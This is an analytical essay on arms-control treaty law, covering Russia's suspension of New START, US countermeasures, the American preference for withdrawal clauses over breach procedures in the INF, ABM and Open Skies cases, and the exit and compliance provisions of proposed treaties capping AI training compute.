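In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by missing the 45-day deadline for holding the postponed session. It argued that the exemption clause was meant for specific problems at specific facilities, and that Russia had not named any. This reading is convincing, since an exemption for every base would cancel the right to inspect. The department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the treaty's weapons limits.

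President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. Parliament passed a law on the suspension the next day. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia's participation in New START treaty* (2023) reports that the law left any decision to resume to the president. Russia notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February and stopped sending treaty notifications the same day.

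As IDSA's *Implications of the New START Suspension* notes, the treaty had a withdrawal clause but did not mention suspension. Russia therefore needed a ground in the general law of treaties.

### Russia's two grounds and the American reply

On the day of Putin's speech, the Russian Foreign Ministry justified the suspension by citing a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances. It based the claim of breach on many complaints taken together, including American missile defences, aid to Ukraine, and Ukrainian attacks on bases covered by the treaty, which it said the United States had helped to organize.

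Under the Danube judgment, most of the conduct Russia complained about could not be a material breach of New START, because the treaty did not regulate it. Russia tried to overcome this by citing the preamble, which refers to indivisible security and mutual trust. But a preamble normally explains a treaty's aims without creating separate duties, and almost any hostile policy would breach a duty of mutual trust.

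One Russian complaint did concern the treaty's limits. The United States had converted some submarine missile launchers and B-52H bombers so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them. Russia said the United States had wrongly removed more than 100 weapons from the count, partly by renaming them and partly through conversions that Russia could not verify. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, so wrongly excluding even one would have put it over the limit.

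The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) responded that the United States had shown Russia both the conversion procedures and the converted items, as the treaty required. It also said the two sides had agreed on extra voluntary measures for the submarine launchers, which Russia could use during inspections. Russia had not requested an inspection since February 2020. Russia also described the alleged American violation as long-standing, yet it agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty. If Russia knew the facts by then, the United States could argue under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention that Russia had accepted the treaty's continuation.

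Russia's claim of changed circumstances was weaker. Ryan (2024), in *Why Russia Is Treating Arms Control Treaties as Bargaining Chips*, points out that, under Article 62, a state may not invoke a change that it caused by breaking an international obligation to another party to the treaty. Russia had invaded Ukraine in violation of the UN Charter, and the Western policy it complained about was largely a response to the invasion. Russia's promise to keep observing the numerical limits also suggests that the change had not radically transformed its main obligation.

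Russia had a somewhat better argument about inspections, since a government at war has reason to worry about foreign officers visiting bases that its enemy has attacked. The United States replied that the treaty let each side protect the facilities it opened to inspectors. Danger at one base might have justified postponing a visit there, but it did not explain why Russia stopped exchanging data or refused to meet.

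On 14 March the United States told Russia in a diplomatic note that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia "remains bound" by the treaty. In its April 2024 compliance report, the U.S. State Department said that Russia had based the suspension on an alleged American material breach and that the United States had not committed a breach of any kind.

Russia had also applied the suspension only a week after announcing it, far less than the three months in Article 65. The United States was in a weak position to insist on that period because it had given Russia only sixty days over the INF Treaty.

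### The rules on countermeasures

The United States then had to decide how to respond to a partner that it considered bound but that was not performing. It chose countermeasures. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for these in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but arbitrators have treated them as good evidence of customary law. The Commission's commentary, reproduced in *Countermeasures*, explains the main conditions:

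- **Purpose.** A state may use countermeasures only to make the wrongdoer stop its violation and repair the harm. It may not use them as punishment.
- **Proportionality.** The response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", in the words of United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, taking into account how grave the violation is and which rights are involved. A state may withhold performance of an unrelated obligation, but it can more easily show proportionality if it withholds the same one.
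- **Reversibility.** The state must choose measures that let it resume performance later, as far as this is possible.
- **Prior demand.** The state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, and must offer to negotiate.

A countermeasure can fail the proportionality test even when the state taking it was wronged. In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia defended its diversion of the river as a response to Hungary's abandonment of the joint works. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but rejected the defence because the diversion was disproportionate.

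A state taking countermeasures also remains bound by any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and the wrongdoer, so it may not protest a violation by shutting down the process the two sides could use to resolve it.

Countermeasures differ from suspension for material breach in several ways:

| | Suspension for material breach | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Violation required | Material breach of the treaty | Any unlawful act that injures the state |
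| The suspending state's obligation | Does not have to be performed for the time being | Remains in force, but the law excuses non-performance |
| The violator's obligation | Also paused | Remains in force |
| Permitted aim | Not specified | Compliance and reparation only |
| End point | None specified | When the violator has complied |

Suspending the whole treaty under Article 60 would have released Russia from the limit of 1,550 warheads. Countermeasures allowed the United States to stop sharing data while still holding Russia to that limit. A senior American official said the government could act "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves", a clearer position than the one it took over the INF Treaty in 2019.

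A state that takes countermeasures acts unlawfully if it is wrong about the other side's violation. The United States ran little risk of this when it withheld data from Russia. If Russia's suspension was valid, it also released the United States from its duty to share data, and if it was invalid, Russia was violating the treaty and the United States could take countermeasures. The dispute over validity mattered more for the warhead limit, which Russia considered voluntary from February 2023 and the United States considered still legally binding.

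### What the United States withheld

After confirming that Russia would not provide the data update due on 30 March 2023, the United States withheld its own. It kept sending Russia notifications about US missiles and launchers for another two months, although Russia had stopped sending any. On 15 May it published its overall totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, but these totals were a small part of the data it had withheld.

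On 1 June 2023 the United States took three further measures, described in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It stopped notifying Russia of changes in the status and location of U.S. missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the flight clearance for their aircraft, and said it would not provide telemetry from U.S. missile launches.

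The department probably did not need the law of countermeasures to justify withholding telemetry. The treaty required the two sides to exchange it only for a number of launches they agreed on each year, and Russia refused to meet to set that number.

The other measures fit the Commission's conditions fairly well. They closely matched what Russia was refusing to do, which supports the claim that they were proportionate. The United States told Russia about them in advance and offered to reverse them if it complied. Reversal would have been incomplete, because a notification is useless after the event it concerns. The Commission used this example to explain why the duty to choose reversible measures is not absolute.

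The purpose of the June measures is more open to criticism. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said they would ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to follow, and would uphold reciprocity. Denying benefits can put pressure on a violator, but as an aim in itself it is closer to retaliation than to the purpose the Commission allowed. Other American statements, including the department's, gave Russia's return to compliance as the goal.

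The United States took no countermeasure that affected the numerical limits. It had no evidence that Russia was significantly above them, so exceeding them would have been hard to defend as proportionate. It also kept notifying Russia of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. Russia had also promised to continue the launch notifications. Both agreements were separate from New START, so they applied whether or not the suspension was valid.

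### Limits that neither side could verify

Russia did not resume inspections or data exchanges. An American official said after talks in late May 2023 that the Russians had "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The countermeasures gave the United States little leverage, because they mostly denied Russia things it had already given up. Russia had chosen to do without American data when it suspended the treaty, and it had not tried to use its inspection rights for three years.

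The loss of verification mattered because Russia was close to the limit. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. The total could change whenever a missile went into storage or a submarine entered long-term maintenance, and without notifications the United States could no longer follow these changes closely.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) assessed with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of the year. That December, Russia repeated that it intended to keep to the limits but refused to discuss the American concerns. The department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty. It did not find that Russia's noncompliance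 threatened American national security.

Nobody outside the two governments can confirm that both kept to the limits. The American assessment gives some support to Russia's promise, and it is useful evidence because the department had little reason to be generous to Russia. It rules out a large build-up but not a small violation.

The suspension did not delay the treaty's expiry, and the treaty could not be extended again, so any continuing limits would have needed a new agreement or parallel promises. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the warhead limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but the Kremlin said it received no formal response, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia ‘no longer bound’ by nuclear arms limits*.

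New START expired on 5 February 2026. TASS quoted the Russian Foreign Ministry as saying that the parties were no longer bound by "any obligations or symmetrical declarations" connected with the treaty. This wording covered the voluntary promises as well as the treaty itself. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also repeated both of the ministry's 2023 grounds for suspension.

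US Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed fears that the treaty's expiry would start an arms race, arguing that Russia had already stopped implementing it in 2023. Radio Svoboda reports that he wanted a new kind of agreement that took account of China, whose arsenal he said had grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that six months after the expiry, the treaty had no successor and the United States was refusing talks under current conditions.

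### Suspension without a time limit

*Treaties in Limbo*, by law student Caroline Zisette in the Fordham International Law Journal, argues that the case exposed a gap in treaty law. The Vienna Convention does not specify how long a suspension may last, or what follows if one party suspends the provisions that make a treaty work. New START thus remained formally in force for almost three years after its inspections, data exchanges and meetings had ended. Zisette proposes clearer rules on how long suspensions may last and which obligations a party may pause, and wants basic verification to continue during disputes.

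She is right about the gap, but a time limit would not have solved this problem. The United States considered the suspension invalid from its first day, and Russia ignored that objection. It could have ignored a deadline too. Her proposal to keep basic verification going is more useful. One way to do this, as with the launch notifications, is to put the most important exchanges in a separate agreement.

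The United States could also have declared a material breach or withdrawn on three months' notice, but either would have meant giving up Russia's legal obligation to observe the limits. It evidently preferred unverified limits to none.

*Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is harsher, calling the 2023 suspension a "confirmation" of the treaty's irrelevance. That goes too far if, as the United States assessed, Russia stayed close to 1,550 warheads. But Russia might have done so anyway, for reasons of cost or strategy, so its restraint would not prove that the treaty still had an effect.

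Suspension also had advantages for Russia. Ryan suggests that it kept New START available as a bargaining chip, because a suspended treaty can resume without a new negotiation. Bugos (2023) reported in *Russia Suspends New START* that Russia's conditions for resuming included an end to American support for Ukraine. Ryan adds that withdrawal would have freed the United States to build up its forces, which Russia presumably did not want.

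Russia had also suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited its members' conventional weapons, in 2007. It objected to American plans for missile defences in Europe. Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007) noted that the treaty let a party withdraw over extraordinary events. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention lets a party suspend a treaty as the treaty itself provides or with the consent of all the other parties. Article 60 also allows suspension for material breach, but the treaty did not limit missile defences.

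Russia cited six "exceptional circumstances" instead. According to Ryan, it demanded that the other parties ratify a revised version of the treaty and said it had no plans for a massive build-up. It stayed in the treaty's consultative group until 2015, so for eight years it could discuss a treaty it was not carrying out. The United States objected to the legal argument in 2008, but the suspension Putin had announced in 2007 lasted until Russia withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023.

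A month after Russia withdrew from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the United States suspended the treaty towards all the remaining parties. The U.S. State Department said that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party, amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Russia had invoked the same doctrine over New START nine months earlier. The American claim was stronger, because the United States had not caused the change and the treaty made much less sense without Russia. But the United States, like Russia, set no end date for its suspension.

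## Why governments choose withdrawal over breach procedures

A government that believes its treaty partner is cheating can suspend the treaty, leave it, or take countermeasures. The three options differ in how much the government has to show and how much it gives up:

| | Suspension for material breach | Withdrawal under a supreme interests clause | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose | A decision that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, usually with a statement of those events | An unlawful act that injures it, and a proportionate response |
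| Who judges | The state itself at first, but the accused can object and start conciliation, which ends in recommendations | The departing state, acting in good faith | The state itself, which answers for any mistake |
| How long it takes | At least three months under the Vienna Convention unless the case is urgent, and longer if a party objects. Custom may require less | The notice period, usually three or six months | No fixed period, but the state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate |
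| What it releases | Both sides from the suspended provisions, while the suspension lasts | The departing state from the whole treaty, for good. A two-party treaty ends for both | Nobody. The law excuses the injured state's non-performance |
| How to undo it | Lift the suspension, and the treaty resumes | Revoke the notice before it takes effect. After that, rejoin or negotiate a new treaty | Resume performance, which the state must do once the violator complies |

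Withdrawal requires the least proof and has the most predictable end date, but it is the hardest to reverse. Since 2001 the United States has used exit clauses to leave the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, but it declared a material breach only over the INF Treaty. Six explanations might account for this preference, though most of the evidence comes from American cases and may not apply to other governments.

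### Protecting secret intelligence

A breach claim is lawful only if the violation happened, so the accuser may have to defend its evidence. If the accuser learned of a missile test from an intercepted signal, revealing that evidence could show the other side which signals to hide. A withdrawal notice avoids this problem because it needs only a statement of events.

Pifer (2015), a former American ambassador to Ukraine, noted that the United States had released few details about the Russian missile. He thought officials were probably worried about "sources and methods", meaning how intelligence agencies obtain information. He was inferring the government's motive more than three years before it left the INF Treaty, so his remark does not show that secrecy influenced the choice of legal route.

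The rest of the INF case counts against this explanation. The United States declared a material breach without revealing how it had detected the violation, and no court had the power to demand more. Shortly before, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had published its account of the missile's tests. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that Russia's furtive testing partly explained the earlier lack of "smoking gun" evidence.

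Secrecy cannot explain the Krasnoyarsk case either, since the Soviet radar was visible to satellites and Reagan still did not declare a breach. Secrecy would be a stronger explanation for a treaty that let the accused state take the dispute to court.

### Ending the obligations for good

Xiouri attributes the American notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty to the limits of Article 60, which lets a single party to a multilateral treaty suspend it but not end it. This too is a scholar's inference. The nearest official evidence is Trump's October 2018 remark that "we're going to terminate the agreement", which Galbraith (2019) quotes in *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*. Trump plainly wanted to end the treaty, but he did not discuss which legal route to use.

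Ending a treaty permanently has a practical advantage over suspending it for a government that wants to build weapons. PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* (2019), an analysis by a Polish research institute, expected new American missiles to enter service in three to five years. If the United States had only suspended the treaty, it would have had to avoid obstructing the treaty's return throughout that time. It would also have lost its grounds for suspension if Russia had scrapped its missiles.

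Two-party treaties are a good test of this explanation because Article 60 allows the injured party to terminate them outright. If the limit on single parties were the main obstacle, governments should invoke breach more often under these treaties. The United States did not invoke breach to terminate the ABM Treaty in 1988 or New START in 2023. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe for sixteen years, which suggests that a government can escape its obligations for a long time without formally leaving.

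Xiouri's explanation therefore fits the INF case, where the United States needed another route if it wanted to end the treaty alone, but it does not account for a general reluctance to invoke breach.

### Matching China's missiles

China never joined the INF Treaty, so it could not breach the treaty by building missiles. The United States could invoke Article 60 only against Russia. The supreme interests clause was broad enough to cover both Russia's breach and China's missiles.

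Officials said openly that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told senators that restrictions on conventional land-based weapons were making it harder to keep up with China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hurd and Chachko noted that intermediate-range ballistic missiles made up about 95 per cent of China's missile force. In a 2014 article, Bolton and the lawyer John Yoo had argued for withdrawal, calling the treaty obsolete "even before Russia cheated". Two days after announcing the exit, Trump said China should be included in the agreement.

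PISM concluded that the prevailing view in the Trump administration was that observing an ineffective treaty constrained the country too much, especially against China. This is an outside analyst's judgment, but officials' statements support it. The withdrawal notice, however, relied only on Russia's violation. The United States also offered to revoke the notice if Russia complied, even though this would have left China's missiles unlimited. That offer is weak evidence of U.S. priorities because officials expected Russia to refuse.

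Some arms control experts argued that the United States did not need the missiles because it could cover targets in Asia from ships and aircraft without violating the treaty. They also said its allies might refuse to host land-based missiles. These objections concern whether leaving was wise, and officials could still have left because they wanted the missiles.

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was more clearly unrelated to cheating, since the United States accused nobody of a violation. But governments with unrelated aims do not always choose withdrawal. In 1988 Reagan's science adviser, William Graham, wanted to get out of the ABM Treaty to advance the Strategic Defense Initiative, and he recommended declaring a material breach. Russia shared the American complaint that the INF Treaty did not bind other missile powers. In 2007 the two governments issued a joint statement in favour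 of giving the treaty a "global character", and in 2013 Putin called the Soviet decision to sign it "debatable to say the least". If the American account is right, Russia responded by violating the treaty instead of withdrawing.

China was very probably one reason the United States left the INF Treaty. It also helps explain why suspension alone was not enough, because the United States would have wanted to keep its new missiles even if Russia had destroyed the 9M729.

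### Having to respond after declaring a breach

The best documentary evidence comes from the Krasnoyarsk debate, because the records show what Reagan's advisers told him while he was deciding. Secretary of State George Shultz thought a breach declaration had "only one possible interpretation." In a message attached to a memorandum from Powell, he said everyone would conclude that the United States was preparing to leave the ABM Treaty.

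Heiser and colleagues on the National Security Council staff foresaw further embarrassment when Congress asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for his opinion, because he might have to admit that the military leaders had not recommended the declaration.

Carlucci, the defense secretary, thought the response could wait. He was right about the law, because Article 60 lets a state invoke a breach but does not require it to act. The others were making a political prediction, and the government's earlier failures to agree on responses made that prediction plausible.

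The INF case is consistent with this explanation but does not fully support it. By December 2018 the United States had begun research on a new missile and was prepared to suspend the treaty. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Pompeo said tests and deployments of new missiles were on hold until the sixty-day deadline. The United States therefore declared a breach once it had a response ready. In the New START dispute, where the United States wanted to keep the limits on Russian warheads, it accused Russia of violations and took countermeasures.

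The explanation accounts better for why a government might avoid declaring a breach than for why it would withdraw, since leaving a treaty is itself a drastic response. Reagan's advisers disagreed over whether to declare a breach. Shultz and Kampelman opposed it largely because they thought others would see it as preparation for withdrawal, which they did not want.

### Counter-claims that nobody will judge

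A government accused of breaching a treaty can respond with its own accusation. At a July 1988 meeting recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States, CIA director William Webster predicted that the Soviet Union would challenge the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales. He also expected it to call an American declaration of breach a tactic to escape the ABM Treaty and win support for missile defence. General Robert Herres of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the Soviet Union might dismantle its own radar and then press the United States to give up the two American ones.

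Soviet conduct partly bore out these predictions, which officials made in a document from the time. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet paper on the dispute from the National Security Archive, follows the American accusation about Krasnoyarsk with a complaint about the new radar at Thule. No neutral body had the power to decide which complaint was stronger.

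A government cannot avoid counter-claims by choosing the exit clause, because they usually begin as soon as it makes a public accusation. The Soviet Union complained about the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales even though Reagan never declared a breach, and Russia accused the United States of INF violations for years before the 2018 declaration.

Withdrawal can reduce the legal effect of counter-claims. In the Danube case, Hungary lost its right to terminate the treaty partly because of its own wrongdoing. A state leaving under a supreme interests clause does not face that test, so a counter-claim may hurt its reputation but will not normally undo its exit.

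The United States has not always wanted a court to settle its treaty disputes, either. Galbraith reports that in October 2018, the month Trump announced the INF exit, the United States also moved to leave two agreements that had allowed Iran and Palestine to sue it at the International Court of Justice. Bolton said these decisions reflected a consistent American policy of rejecting the Court's jurisdiction. Such choices partly explain why there is no body to settle competing breach claims.

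### American law on leaving treaties

In practice, American presidents leave treaties without asking Congress. When the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to rule on President Carter's termination of the Taiwan treaty, four justices thought the question was political and unsuitable for a court, and Justice Lewis Powell thought the case was premature. Koplow (2020), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, argues that the result might have been different if Congress as a whole had legislated against the withdrawal.

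Under the American Law Institute's current restatement of foreign relations law, which Galbraith quotes, a president may withdraw from a treaty either on the treaty's own terms or on a ground that international law provides. A president could therefore rely on a valid claim of breach instead of an exit clause.

An exit clause may still be safer domestically. The legal scholar Curtis Bradley has suggested that if international law keeps a treaty in force, the president acting alone may be unable to end its status in American law. Giving proper notice under an exit clause avoids that argument, which could be raised against a president who was wrong about a breach. But the advantage is small, because American courts have so far declined to stop a president from leaving a treaty.

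The INF case counts against the explanation that domestic law determines whether a government suspends a treaty or withdraws from it. Congress had endorsed suspension for material breach but not withdrawal, so domestic law would have given Trump more reason to suspend the treaty than to leave it. American law also cannot explain what other governments do.

Congress has since tried to make withdrawal harder. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the defence policy law for 2024 forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Justice Department lawyers took the opposite view of the president's powers in 2020, during the dispute over the Open Skies Treaty.

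### The Open Skies exit as a further test

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States, Russia and 22 other countries signed it in 1992, and it came into force in 2002. By 2020 it had 34 parties. Each had to accept a set number of flights, which were meant to build trust and help check compliance with other agreements.

Pompeo announced the American exit on 21 May 2020. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the violations he alleged:

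- Russia refused flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two Georgian regions under Russian occupation.
- It limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania.
- In 2019 it turned down an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise.
- It designated a refuelling airfield in Crimea, which the United States saw as an attempt to gain acceptance of the annexation.

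The United States had already answered some Russian restrictions with its own, limiting flights over Hawaii and barring them over two Air Force bases. Russia denied the accusations and published a list of alleged American violations. The U.S. withdrawal took effect on 22 November, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020).

Protecting intelligence was not a plausible reason to avoid a breach claim here, because Russia had refused the flights openly. A state that was refused a flight could prove it without revealing secrets. Only one American complaint, that Russia was using its flights to map targets for a possible attack, rested on little published evidence. The political scientist Justin Key Canfil added that the treaty did not forbid using the images this way.

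The US decision fits better with a wish to end its obligations permanently. Because the treaty had 34 parties, the United States could not terminate it alone under Article 60, but it could leave on six months' notice without citing extraordinary events. This is an inference, since no official gave it as the reason.

The strongest evidence indicates that the United States had reasons beyond Russia's violations for leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, traces doubts about the treaty back to 1993. A Senate committee thought then that it would bring the United States only "marginal direct benefit", partly because satellites could collect better information. General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking American military officer,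 said in 2017 that there was a compelling argument that Russia gained more from the flights. Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper wrote in their 2020 notice to Congress that the United States derived no intelligence benefit from the treaty. These doubts about the treaty's value could be reasons to withdraw, but they could not support a claim of material breach.

A breach claim over the Open Skies Treaty would also have been harder to defend to allies than the INF claim. Twelve European governments said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the American decision to withdraw and still found the treaty useful. German Foreign Minister Heiko Maas said the violations did not justify leaving, and that he and his French, Polish and British counterparts had repeatedly told Pompeo so.

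A bill the House considered in 2019 would have written the difference between the two routes into law. It would have blocked money for suspending or leaving the treaty unless the secretaries of state and defense certified one of two things. The first was that Russia was in material breach and was not returning to compliance, but this required the agreement of all the other parties, which, read literally, included Russia. The second was that withdrawal was in the interest of national security and that the secretaries had consulted the other parties. The bill shows that some lawmakers expected a breach claim to need wider approval than an exit.

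The law Congress passed dropped the breach option. Section 1234 of the defence policy law for 2020 required the two secretaries to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. As worded, this duty did not apply to suspension, so in this respect American law made it simpler to suspend the treaty than to leave it.

The Trump administration gave notice immediately. The executive branch's own lawyers, in the Office of Legal Counsel, argued that the waiting period was unconstitutional because only the president has the power to use a treaty's withdrawal clause. The House Foreign Affairs Committee condemned the decision as a violation of the law. Koplow thought a court would have found the president's authority at its weakest when he acted against a statute, though he considered the outcome hard to predict.

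Waiting 120 days would have delayed the exit until after the next presidential term began in January 2021. Joe Biden, who won the November 2020 election, had criticized the withdrawal as short-sighted. Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar and former diplomat, suggested that the other parties could pause the treaty's activities until Biden took office and then let him cancel the exit. Koplow saw little sign that they would. He also described Galbraith's theory that a president can rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote because the original consent survives. Nobody had tested this theory, and the usual view is that rejoining requires a new two-thirds vote.

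On this evidence, American governments have chosen withdrawal mainly when they wanted to be permanently free of a treaty, often not only because of the cheating. The limits of Article 60 made the withdrawal clause more useful in multilateral treaties. Fear of what must follow a breach declaration explains Reagan's restraint well but explains the withdrawals poorly. Domestic law has affected how quickly presidents leave treaties more than whether they use withdrawal or breach procedures.

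### Exit as a last remedy, and its effect on review

Withdrawal can still be an honest response to cheating. Gray and Costlow argued in August 2018 that the United States had run out of better options under the INF Treaty. Two meetings of the Special Verification Commission had failed, and neither American missile research nor more than $6 billion in extra spending on European defence had changed Russia's conduct. They thought that staying in the treaty would suggest to future partners that the United States did not take violations seriously. They added that a Russian promise to comply would have meant little, since the treaty no longer allowed inspections.

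The American government made the same general argument about Open Skies, saying in a statement quoted in JURIST's *US withdraws from open skies surveillance treaty* (2020) that it could not stay in arms control agreements that the other side violated. This argument is persuasive for a weapons limit, where a state that keeps complying may become less secure. It is less persuasive for observation flights, because the United States and its allies could still fly over most of Russia.

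Stephen Rademaker, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, warned Congress in 2014 that Russia might welcome an American exit from the INF Treaty. He thought Russia alone should bear the political consequences of ending it. Two Democratic congressmen, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, later complained that withdrawal gave Russia a "free pass". Allied support in 2019 reduced the political damage to the United States, but Rademaker was right that exit did not punish Russia, since it removed the legal limit Russia had been evading.

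A broader objection is that easy withdrawal weakens review from the start. Parties that can leave on their own judgment have less reason to create a body that can settle disputed facts. The accuser does not need a ruling before it leaves, and the accused may not mind its leaving. The INF Treaty seems to support this objection, because its parties let inspections expire and gave its commission no power to make findings.

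New START is a strong counterexample. Either side could leave on three months' notice, yet the two governments agreed to inspect each other's bases and did so hundreds of times before the system broke down. Easy exit evidently does not prevent states from accepting close inspection. The objection is more convincing for disputes after an accusation, because a government that can leave at will has less reason to keep working through the disagreement.

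The Open Skies Treaty shows this danger most clearly. In March 2020 the American ambassador James Gilmore reported that Russia had recently allowed a flight near Kaliningrad and had promised to be less restrictive about flights over a major exercise. Two months later the United States announced its exit. Some of the remaining disputes, such as the one over Crimea, concerned territory, and the treaty probably could not resolve them. But Russia had begun to move on two of the American complaints, so withdrawal was not yet the only remedy left for them. The treaty required the parties to hold a conference after a withdrawal notice, and they met online on 6 July to consider the effects of the American departure. The conference did not have to determine whether Russia had broken the treaty.

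## Compliance review and exit in an AI treaty

No treaty that limits the development of AI is in force in late 2026, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. If they concluded one, the general rules on breach and exit would apply wherever the treaty did not set its own. Two recent proposals include sharply different rules for leaving such a treaty.

### What governments have agreed so far

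The closest existing treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) that only the European Union had ratified it by September 2026.

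The Council of Europe's AI convention would not limit AI development even if it were in force. Article 3 excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. A government that secretly trained a military model would probably not violate the convention.

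The convention's clauses on disputes and exit are light. Parties settle disagreements by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through their regular conference. A party may leave at any time on about three months' notice without giving a reason. Portfolio notes that the conference would interpret the convention and monitor how parties carry it out, but it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions.

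These clauses suit a human rights treaty. If one government uses AI to abuse its own citizens, the other parties gain nothing by doing the same, so they have little use for a right to suspend the treaty. A limit on AI development would be interdependent, like a missile cap, meaning that each party's compliance would depend on the others'.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure restrains development or includes verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which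 are voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental war.

In November, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, so neither government could invoke Article 60 if the other broke the agreement. Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an early treaty unlikely.

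### Two proposals for a limit on training

Most proposals for limiting AI development would cap compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a system. In a training run, many chips work together for days or months to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that believes that AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban anyone from keeping more computing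 power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap, signed by the NATO states and China, and asks how it should end. His paper, written for a machine learning conference workshop, gives much less attention to cheating.

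| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, which the parties may extend by two |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Twelve months | Four months |
| Duties during notice | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and help certify that the state cannot build dangerous AI | None specified |
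| After exit | The state remains open to "protective actions", including military strikes | None specified |
| If another party cheats | Clarification, inspection, sanctions, then protective actions | Sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, as under other treaties |
| No withdrawal clause | Not considered | Preferred if no capable state stays outside |

The withdrawal clause in Scher and colleagues opens with the usual supreme interests wording, then imposes duties that remove most of what a state normally gains by leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties. They want barriers to exit because one departure could set off a race in which other states also leave.

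The withdrawal clause penalizes a party that leaves because another party cheated. If A gives notice because B is secretly training a model above the cap, A must hand over or disable its own chips, while B keeps whatever it has hidden. Withdrawal would therefore be useless to A as a response to cheating, and A would have to rely on the Council or on force.

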